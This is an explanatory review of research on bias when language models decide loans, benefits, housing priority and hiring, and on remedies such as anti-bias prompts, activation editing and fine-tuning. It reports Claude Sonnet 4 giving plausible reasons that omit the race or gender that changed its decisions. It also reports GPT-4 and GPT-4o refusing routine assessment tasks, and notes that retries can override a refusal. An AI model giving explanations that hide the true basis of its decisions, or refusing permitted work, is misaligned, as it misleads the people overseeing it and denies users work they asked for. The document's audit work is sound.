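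The format of the data changed accuracy, but no format was best for every model and dataset. Full sentences helped Llama 3 70B on the Ghanaian data, while plain lists and simple text worked best for two finance models on the German data. In the default format, none of the ten models beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy but had mixed effects on fairness.

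They measured fairness between men and women, not between races. One of their measures was the equal-opportunity gap:

equal-opportunity gap = difference between men and women in the approval rate of applicants who deserved a loan

The study concludes that the two more natural formats improved accuracy but could make gender gaps worse. The evidence for the accuracy improvement is stronger. Each test set contained only about 120 to 290 applications, so large gender gaps could arise by chance. A program that guessed at random, and so couldn't have discriminated, had equal-opportunity gaps of 0.38 in Germany and 0.35 in the United States. The largest gap for any language model in the default format was 0.17.

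Some of the perfect fairness scores are also uninformative. Several models approved or rejected almost everyone, and a model that gives every applicant the same answer has no gap between groups. Llama 3 8B scored 0.00 on both fairness measures in all three countries, the same as two dummy programs, one that approved every applicant and one that rejected every applicant.

### Why loan and résumé audits disagree

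The way race is signalled explains much of why the loan gaps are so large. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell from 8.5 points when race was stated to 1.3 when a name signalled it, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues found for résumés. But the model still approved Black applicants less often, so the type of signal doesn't explain why the loan and résumé gaps differ in direction.

The level of risk is similarly limited as an explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was wider for weaker applications but did not reverse. Résumé screeners usually accept a smaller share of applicants than these loan models do, so if risk were the main explanation, their gaps should be wider and still disadvantage Black applicants.

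Model version probably explains some of the difference between old and new audits. The five current models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no significant gaps in loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on both hiring and loans. Every racial effect their method flagged in hiring favoured Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. In one loan result, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. This result concerns religion rather than race, but it suggests that newer models can favour minorities in lending too.

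Model version can't be the whole explanation, because audits of models from the same years disagree. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, but it charged Black applicants more in all four conditions of Cook and Kazinnik's loan tests, although the difference was only 4 or 5 basis points with a full application. The model's age can't explain this change in direction, though the two teams may have run it with different settings.

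The remaining explanation is the task, especially the kind of answer it requires. All eight models in the mortgage experiment recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the models with no approval gap. Similarly, models suggested lower pay for women in hiring. Both results may arise because interest rates and salaries differ between groups in the training text and post-training leaves those differences in place. Black borrowers in Bowen and colleagues' sample of real mortgages did pay about 15 basis points more before any adjustment for risk.

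This is still a guess, and it doesn't explain why several models also *approved* Black applicants less often. To test it, researchers would need to have the same models make yes-or-no decisions and set amounts in both hiring and lending, using the same race labels and names.

Newer models still show bias in some parts of a loan application. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage paperwork, including finding transfers from abroad in an applicant's bank statements. The researchers inserted transfers that differed only in the sender's name. Seven models classified 15.7% of transfers from senders with English names as foreign, compared with 52.9% for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. An applicant could face extra questions about money from a relative who lives nearby, and an audit of only the final loan decision might not reveal why.

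### The nearest evidence from a real lender

No one appears to have published an audit of a language model that a lender uses to approve or price loans. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for mortgage decisions, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a worst case.

The closest substitute is *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a large American online lending platform. The platform fully automated its decisions, but it used a conventional underwriting model that didn't use race or gender. The researchers studied 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and estimated each borrower's race from their name and address, and their gender from their first name.

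One audit of a lending platform compared profits instead of matched applications. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A lower return suggests that the lender charged a group too little for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So the platform's prices were relatively favourable to Black borrowers and men, the reverse of the racial result in the mortgage experiment.

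The likely cause was inaccurate risk estimates. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a substitute model from the same applicant data. The model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but a lender could not legally do that.

The audit covers only prices, because refused loans earn no profit to compare. It also shows a limit of name-swapping. The platform's underwriting model did not receive names, so swapping them would have produced no gap, even though its prices were more favourable to some groups than others.

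## What tests of benefit and aid decisions have found

A language model could do three tasks in a benefits system: advise people on whether they qualify, apply the eligibility rules to a case, or rank people when there isn't enough help for everyone. There is much less evidence on these tasks than on hiring. Résumé audits have covered dozens of models and hundreds of thousands of matched applications, and large studies of human employers provide a baseline. For benefits, only a few studies cover each task, and most use invented cases. Nobody appears to have published a matched-application audit of a model deciding claims for food aid or unemployment pay.

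Published accounts of work with public agencies describe more modest uses. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department on unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to question them. A language model suggested topics and drafted questions for the official, who could edit them and still made the decision. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a model read a Canadian child welfare agency's case notes to track whether families were meeting their goals, and missed developments that took professional judgement to spot. Both were research trials, and neither establishes that an agency relies on a language model for advice, eligibility decisions or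 ranking in 2026.

The Colorado officials rated the tool highly, and it did much better than the questioning in past cases. But officials who used it did not work better or faster than a control group without it. The claims data had to stay on the agency's own system, so the team could only use open models that ran there. Other agencies with sensitive data may face the same limit. If so, test results for the best commercial models would be little guide to the models those agencies actually use.

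### Advice that changes with the user

The way people write can reveal their gender, age or ethnicity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether this changes the advice language models give them. The researchers added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chat models, as if the same person had asked it.

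One set of 100 questions covered 50 American government benefits, with one question about an eligible person and one about an ineligible person for each benefit. In one question, a low-income member of an American Indian tribe asked about a particular type of financial assistance. The question contained all the relevant facts, so the earlier conversation should not have changed the answer.

Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. This is both a chat failure and a benefits failure, because someone who is told she doesn't qualify may never apply, and the agency will then have no rejection for an auditor to find.

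The effect was probably small. The published chart's scale runs to about 0.05 in log odds, a shift that would lower a 50% chance of hearing "eligible" to about 49%. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so the models might have wrongly discouraged eligible women or been more accurate with ineligible ones. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their gender outright, so writing style isn't necessarily the cause.

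The direction of the gender gap also depended on the question. Llama 3 recommended higher starting salaries to women than to men and gave women more favourable answers about their legal rights, but it was less likely to say they were eligible for benefits. A chat test about salaries would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for benefits, even though the model and the earlier conversations were the same in all three tests.

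### How accurate the advice is

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps more than 37 million Americans buy food, has rules that vary by state and sometimes by county. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions that SNAP applicants and recipients might ask, using marking criteria that policy experts checked. As of 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 76.93%. Answers can lose marks for omissions as well as errors, so this score doesn't mean the model misinformed 23% of people about their eligibility.

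In June, the company had compared twelve models under four conditions. The table gives their average scores:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single question and answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Model can ask follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Testing models with a single question and no web search also did not reliably predict which would do best with both aids. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third place to tenth, while MiniMax-M3 rose from seventh to second. The rank correlation between the two conditions, calculated from the published scores, is 0.48. The short test therefore predicted the ranking to some extent, but not well enough for an agency to choose a model by it, even though the subject and the marking were the same.

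The models did worst where the answer depended on local office procedures. They averaged only 41.2% on benefit denials, but that figure is based on three questions.

Bad advice can also reach people through staff. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studies how a chatbot's accuracy affects the guidance nonprofit caseworkers give. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

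Vals AI doesn't compare users from different groups, and Kearney and colleagues didn't analyse accuracy, so it is still unknown whether the wrong answers affect some groups more than others.

### Applying the rules to a case

The closest test of a model applying eligibility rules comes from health care. Seo (2026) gave models a guideline document and reimbursement cases, some of which lacked the information needed to decide. The models correctly classified most of the clearly eligible and clearly ineligible cases but were unreliable when information was missing. Their most common error was to fill the gap with an assumption and classify the case as eligible.

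That error favours the applicant at first, but a SNAP office that pays someone too much can later demand the money back. Restricting the model to fixed answers could make the problem worse, as it did when Lee's small models had to recognise that no software tool fitted a request.

Simple remedies didn't help. Converting the guideline to structured text made the results worse, and prompts that guided the models through its structure made no significant difference. Web search didn't help either, and the models used it in at most 3.2% of cases.

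Officials often make mistakes too. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. A fair comparison would give officials and models the same cases and count wrongful approvals and wrongful denials separately. Suitable questions are starting to appear, such as the 500 in *SNAP scenarios*, which were written to reflect how often different errors occur in real SNAP payments.

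Agencies could also avoid using the model on individual cases. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* describes experiments at Georgetown University on using models to turn benefits policy into code. Ordinary software could then apply the code to every applicant, so a name or dialect couldn't influence the model's judgement. But one mistake in the code would affect everyone it covered.

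### Ranking homeless households

American cities usually have far more homeless households than places in long-term housing. Many have ranked these households with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that gives points for signs of vulnerability such as chronic illness or time spent sleeping outdoors. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave real questionnaire answers from St. Louis to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They chose models that could run on their own computers because the data was confidential.

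The models compared two households at a time and chose which to prioritise for housing. The researchers sampled about 40% of all possible pairs (roughly 97,000 comparisons for the 698 families) and combined each model's choices into a ranking. They then repeated the process. The two rankings from the same model often had little in common, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.48 (1 would mean an identical order).

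The rankings also had almost no relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were all negative. But the prompt for choosing which household to prioritise for housing did not specify vulnerability as the criterion, so the models may have ranked households on something other than what the VI-SPDAT measures.

To compare the rankings with caseworkers' decisions, the researchers calculated how often a household that received intensive help ranked above one that didn't. A random ranking would score 50%. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 69%, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, the official scores and the models were all between 51% and 57%. Low figures are partly to be expected, because who gets housing also depends on what is available that week.

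A separate test measured agreement between eight models, including GPT-4, on ten published pairs of households. When the models were given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the lower-risk household and GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one. Two cities using different models could therefore apply opposite principles without either having chosen to. GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, but the researchers repeated the prompt until it answered. An automated system that retries failed requests could override a refusal in the same way.

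### More consistent rankings

A year later, the same team got far more stable results from the same households. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues defined vulnerability in the prompt, allowed ties and asked for a short explanation. They measured the agreement between two runs with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of households in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

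A tau of 0.90 means that the two rankings put 95% of pairs in the same order. Llama 3 8B appeared in both studies:

| Group | Households | Agreement between runs, 2025 | Agreement between runs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The 2025 figures use Spearman's correlation instead of tau. Spearman's usually gives higher values, so the change of measure can't explain the improvement. The prompt is the most likely reason, though the team also changed how it extracted the decisions. Some replies named one household and then gave reasons for choosing the other, so a second model had to determine which one was meant.

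The new study also counted circular judgements, in which a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. It turns the count into a consistency score:

consistency = 1 − circular triples found ÷ the most that could occur

For long lists, this score is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of all triples that are circular. The three models tested scored from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triples were circular, compared with 25% if every pair were decided at random. Llama had the fewest circular judgements, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most repeatable rankings of homeless households. For emergency-department patients, the models' repeatability was nearly the same, at about 0.90.

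These figures depend on the length of the list. Agreement between runs rose as the researchers added households, because each household then took part in more comparisons and the random errors averaged out. A city ranking 30 households with the same share of comparisons should expect a less stable order than one ranking 600. A stable order can still be unfair, since a model that always put one group last could get a perfect score on both measures. The study didn't measure differences between groups.

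### Appeals for money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) measured group differences in how fourteen models treated appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, modelled them on real GoFundMe campaigns and gave them names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several together or divided $10,000 among them.

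When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places below white claimants, equivalent to dropping one place in about one list out of 15. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places lower, which is within the margin of error, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. The reversal from higher scores to lower rankings is therefore well supported only for Asian claimants, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not find it in hiring or lending.

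The models divided $10,000 among four claimants, and how they divided it depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals differed only in a name that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. It did so only 2% of the time when the appeals also described different situations, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of an average share. Some of the increase may be noise, because the measure ignores which group gained, so random variation always adds to the gap.

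Rating people one at a time can also hide a preference completely. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a CV. They approved every request they saw alone. When they could help only one of two people, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South, while two small open models favoured those from the Global North. The study tested academic favours rather than benefits, but a benefits office that tests a model on single cases and then uses it to ration places could miss a preference in the same way.

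In Lukk's test, the reason for a person's need affected the amount they received far more than their name did. People whose trouble came from outside causes, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. The second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking. Mentioning treatment or another attempt to change added $795. The amounts also depended on the wording, and asking who was "most deserving" more than doubled the typical gap between outside causes and people's own choices.

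People also consider fault when they judge need, and a charity might want a model to do the same. But if fault is not a criterion in a public programme's rules, a model that gives less to someone who lost a job through drinking is misapplying those rules.

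## Instructions against bias and the effect of realistic context

An anti-bias instruction is a sentence in the prompt that tells a model to ignore race, gender or other protected traits. It costs an employer almost nothing and often works well in short tests. For example, it worked well when Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias in mortgage decisions.

Tamkin (2023) and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had already tried such instructions on a much wider range of decisions. They had a language model write 70 short scenarios, such as whether to offer someone a job or approve a loan, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups:

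70 scenarios × 9 ages × 3 genders × 5 racial groups = 9,450 questions

Without instructions against bias, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. The researchers then added sentences to the prompt saying that discrimination is illegal, asking the model to ignore demographic details, or stressing that this was "really really important". The most effective instructions greatly reduced the differences between groups. But each scenario described a person in only about a paragraph, and the researchers warned that results could differ with the longer material used in real decisions.

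### Adding a company to the prompt

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt is more like one an employer would use. The researchers took up to 120 real IT résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. The bare prompt contained little more than the résumé and the request. The fuller prompt said that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT jobs in three cities and included several paragraphs about company culture from Meta's careers page.

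Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- **Law:** a reminder that it is illegal to discriminate.
- **Both directions:** a warning adapted from Tamkin's study, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.
- **Assumptions:** advice to check whether a missing requirement is truly necessary or might unfairly exclude a protected group.
- **Principles:** three paragraphs on fair hiring, which say that favouring any race replaces one bias with another.

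The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose to interview Black candidates than white ones. The first column is an average over the four instructions, calculated from the published interview rates.

| Model | Bare prompt | Meta, law | Meta, both directions | Meta, assumptions | Meta, principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
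| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The gap with the fuller prompt reached almost 12 points, averaged over the instructions. The models also favoured women, though usually by less. Mistral's gender gap rose from almost zero to 6.8 points.

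No instruction was best for every model. The warning against discrimination in either direction worked far better than the others for Mistral, but it was one of the two worst for Gemini. For GPT-4o, the gap was 1.3 points with the simple legal reminder and 9.6 with the advice on hidden assumptions. That advice may encourage favouritism, since following it means overlooking requirements that could exclude protected groups.

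All the published results come from prompts that included an instruction against bias, so they don't show what the gap would have been with the fuller prompt alone. The instructions may have narrowed the gap, widened it or had no effect. The experiment shows only that they did not reliably remove it.

The bare prompt did give a useful warning in one case. GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points with the bare prompt and by 6.1 points with the fuller one.

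### Stricter standards and other companies

The fuller prompt also made the models more selective. Mistral's interview rate fell from 87% to 40%, and GPT-4o's from 75% to 59%. As in the loan audits, a model that approves nearly everyone can show only a small gap between groups, so some of the bias may have been present under the bare prompt but hidden by the high interview rates.

A rough calculation suggests that the stricter standard explains only part of the increase. If being Black had changed the odds of an interview by the same factor in both prompts, GPT-4o's gap would have grown from 1.1 points to about 1.5, but it grew to 6.6. Mistral's would have grown from 1.9 to about 4, but it grew to 11.6. The calculation assumes that all résumés are equally close to the cutoff, so the stricter standard could explain more of the increase than these figures suggest.

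The results also changed with the company. In another test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Meta with General Motors and told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Gemma 2's average racial gap was 5.3 points, up from 2.1 with Meta, while Mistral's was 5.7, down from 11.6. An employer who tested both models with Meta's text would have expected a much larger difference between them. (The models did not take the 10% rule literally, and Mistral still chose to interview about two thirds of the candidates.)

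The top-10% rule mattered more when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. With Meta's text alone, this reasoning cut Gemini's racial gap to 0.2 points, but adding the rule brought the gap back to about 7 points. Karvonen and Marks say that reasoning eliminated the bias until the rule brought it back. That describes Gemini better than GPT-4o, which still favoured Black candidates by 3.8 points when it reasoned without the rule.

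The language about diversity on Meta's careers page was one possible cause of the context effect. When the researchers deleted it, the models they retested still favoured Black and female candidates by similar amounts. The models did the same for a job in Texas at Palantir, a data-analysis company, although Palantir's text also mentioned people's varied backgrounds. The cause remains unclear.

Added company text can also lower the scores of minority candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports on six small models that rated how well a job suited a candidate whose race the prompt stated. Each of 20 jobs had two advertisements, one that welcomed applicants from under-represented groups and one that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". The second kind sharply lowered the scores of non-white candidates. These models had between 3 and 8 billion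 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones may react differently.

### Clues from a college

Many employers remove names from applications. To test whether that is enough to prevent racial bias, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. For Black candidates the college was Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, and for white candidates it was Georgetown or Emory. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta.

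When the prompt included Meta's text, all four open models favoured graduates of the Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, and between 2 and 3 points for the other two. In Cook and Kazinnik's loan tests, by contrast, all five models charged Howard graduates more than Brigham Young graduates when the models were given the full application. So the effect of a person's college can reverse from one kind of decision to another.

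Colleges also differ in prestige, region and courses, so the gap isn't necessarily about race. The best evidence that race played a part is that the researchers' remedy shrank the college gap too. They designed it to neutralise racial signals, using examples that contained no college information.

Other details can reveal candidates' demographics more completely. Gemini 3 Flash almost always identified the ethnicity of candidates in Tan and colleagues' Singapore résumés correctly, mainly because of the languages listed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.97 with all the clues present and 0.13 after the researchers removed the last remaining clue, the languages. Gender was harder to hide by deleting a single line, because activities, volunteering and hobbies all provided clues.

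### Two explanations for one résumé

A recruiter may not be able to catch these biases by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three models for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o check it as well. They found none, even in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased.

A follow-up test of Claude Sonnet 4 used its built-in reasoning mode and a prompt that limited interviews to 20 of more than 200 applicants. Claude chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

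In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same military IT career. Claude listed the same strengths for both, including about 20 years of experience, and the same weaknesses, including a poorly presented résumé. It concluded that Williams was worth interviewing despite the formatting, but that Baker's outdated résumé format and lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier.

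Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself. Most résumés contain something to praise and something to criticise, so a model can justify either answer without mentioning the detail that made the difference. The problem is visible only when someone compares the answers for two applications that are identical except for the name, such as Tamika and Todd, and an employer never receives such a pair.

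Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up race unprompted. For one race-related detail, it did so in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions give a reviewer more to examine, but they don't necessarily mean that race influenced the answer. In loan decisions, for example, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

### Editing the model's activations

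Instead of asking a model to ignore race and gender, Karvonen and Marks tried to take away the information. As a model reads, each of its layers turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some combinations of those numbers differ consistently between, for example, text about a Black person and text about a white person. The remedy finds that difference and sets it to a neutral value:

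1. Run the model on Tamkin's short scenarios, with versions for each group, and record the activations.
2. Average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
3. Subtract r₂ from r₁ and divide each number by how much it normally varies, so that naturally large numbers don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
4. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
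5. When the model reads a real application, move every activation v to the midpoint along u.

In symbols, where a dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results:

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the white average is 3 along the direction and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.7 and 1.2 would both move to 2, and their components at right angles to the direction would stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer.

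The edit worked much better than the instructions. This table shows the average racial gap with Meta's text, in points, and the effect on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Positive gaps favour Black candidates.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
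| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but they averaged it over the four instructions. With the advice on hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. In the college test, under one instruction, it switched from favouring graduates of the Black colleges to favouring graduates of the white ones by 4.5 points.

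The edit also changed the overall interview rates, which the gap between groups doesn't show. With Mistral, it closed the gap mostly by lowering the rate for Black candidates from 46% to about 33%, while the rate for white candidates barely moved from 34%. With Gemma 3 12B, it raised both rates to 67%, from 48% for white candidates and 59% for Black candidates. An employer using a fixed pass mark would need to reset it.

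This remedy requires access to a model's internal numbers, which an employer has when it runs an open model but not when it pays to use Claude or GPT-4o. Cook and Kazinnik also adjusted internal representations in their loan study, but this removed only about a third of the gaps, so the good results in hiring may not carry over to every task.

### Asking for reasons or for diversity

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models: When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager* (April 2026) tested two other additions to the prompt. One asked the model to explain its answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. The study began as a 2024 master's thesis at MIT, and the seven models it tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are from 2023 and early 2024.

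The models assessed 120 résumés from 24 fields, with either typical male and female names or neutral names followed by pronouns. They answered separate questions about whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. Neither addition reliably reduced the gender differences, though both worked somewhat better on pay, where the bias tended to favour men. Asking for reasons also cut the share of candidates the models would hire by between 15% and 40%.

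The study's measure of bias makes it hard to say how much either remedy helped or hurt. For each pair of genders, it takes 1 minus the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the model treated both groups alike. It then averages these figures:

bias = average of (1 − p-value)

A p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap, so with thousands of answers, small and large gaps can both be highly significant. Still, some of the changes are too large to ignore. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in hiring by pronoun with the basic prompt (p = 0.26), but an extremely significant one when the prompt mentioned diversity. The added instruction was to evaluate fairly and without bias, but the model may have treated it as a request to favour certain groups.

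### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between bare and fuller prompts on models released in 2026. Several later studies address parts of it, but their findings differ on how large the problem is.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without an instruction to disregard name and gender completely. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and made versions of each with 12 male and 12 female names. The prompt named a fictional Japanese employer and a specific job. Without the instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale than men with the same résumé. The gap was 0.137 with the instruction, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers tried only one wording, and Karvonen and Marks's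 results show how much the wording can matter.

Replacing the name with a placeholder almost eliminated the gap, which was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. This shows that removing names works when nothing else on the résumé reveals gender, but the Singapore résumés suggest that something else often does. The placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the applications that contained it.

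Arcuschin and colleagues used Karvonen and Marks's résumé set to test hiring decisions by seven models, four of which Karvonen and Marks had also tested. They found gaps of 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black applicants, smaller than the 6 to 12 points they attribute to the earlier study. They think the gaps were smaller because their models reasoned before answering. Their strict statistical tests could also have missed some effects. These results support the direction of the earlier result, but they did not vary the amount of context.

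The strongest evidence against a large, general context effect comes from Gao and colleagues, who also used real job postings but found racial gaps of at most about 3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies tested, favoured Black candidates by 8.4 points with Meta's text but by only 0.37 points in Gao and colleagues' larger audit, where it approved a slightly smaller share of candidates. So neither a realistic prompt nor a low approval rate always produces a large gap. The two audits used different jobs and résumés, and possibly different versions of the model, any of which could explain the difference.

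### Testing the prompt that the employer will use

Karvonen and Marks's two prompts both asked for a hiring decision about the same kind of résumé, with the same answer format and anti-bias instructions, but results from the bare prompt predicted results from the fuller one poorly. Gemma 3 12B favoured white candidates very slightly with the bare prompt and had the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates with the fuller one. A general chat test differs from a real screening system in many more ways, so there is less reason to expect it to predict the system's behaviour.

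The safest audit therefore tests the complete prompt the employer will use, including the company description and any rule about how many people to accept. The employer should repeat the audit whenever the prompt changes, even if the model stays the same. Auditing is harder for a supplier that sells one screener to many companies, because each customer adds different text. The supplier could test a range of customers' prompts and report the worst result as well as the average, since the average gap could be small even if a few customers have large ones.

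The audit also needs enough résumés. In most of Karvonen and Marks's tests, each model judged 222 pairs of Black and white candidates per instruction, so a gap of one percentage point came from about two decisions. That sample is large enough to detect a gap of 10 points but not to rule out small ones.

Finding a warning sign of bias inside the model would take less work than testing it with realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks looked for one by measuring which internal features most influenced the yes-or-no answer in simple tests. Models in which more of those features related to race or gender seemed to show more bias in the realistic prompts. But the researchers had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that they could have picked out a pattern by chance. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

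## What fine-tuning changes and what stays inside the model

A new prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning changes it, because it trains the model further on examples of a particular task. An employer might collect 20,000 old applications with the recruiters' decisions and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers resemble theirs. For each example, training lowers this number:

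loss = −log(probability the model gave to the recorded decision)

A model that gave the recruiter's actual decision a 90% chance has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30. Agreeing with the recruiter lowers the loss, whether or not the recruiter was prejudiced.

A model fine-tuned on past decisions can therefore learn a bias that it never showed in chat. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites an Amazon résumé ranker, publicly reported in 2018, that learned from old hiring data to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". By the same logic, fine-tuning on even-handed decisions could remove a bias the model already had.

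An employer can also correct the examples before fine-tuning, for instance by adding a copy of each application with a different name and the same decision. That should teach the model to ignore names, but it may not change how the model treats dialect or career breaks unless the copies vary those too.

Adjusting billions of weights is expensive, so a cheaper method freezes them and trains a small add-on. The common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), corrects a large table of weights W with one column of numbers, b, multiplied by one row, a (or with a few of each):

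new W = W + b × a

The original weights are all still there, so old associations may survive underneath the new behaviour.

### Whether earlier bias predicts later bias

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning makes it fairer afterwards. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each of 28 occupations they calculated:

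ratio = share of women's biographies classified correctly ÷ share of men's classified correctly

Before fine-tuning a model to classify people by occupation, researchers weakened its gender associations, added random noise to it or replaced it with a version that had no earlier training. The ratios between how often the classifier recognised men and women in each occupation hardly changed. However much the researchers weakened the associations, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. The version with no earlier training produced almost the same pattern across occupations as the normal model, with a correlation of 0.93.

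The fine-tuning data explained far more. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was about 6.5% higher. But balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation had almost no effect, perhaps because the biographies still described men and women in different words. An employer that only balances these numbers in its training data may get the same result.

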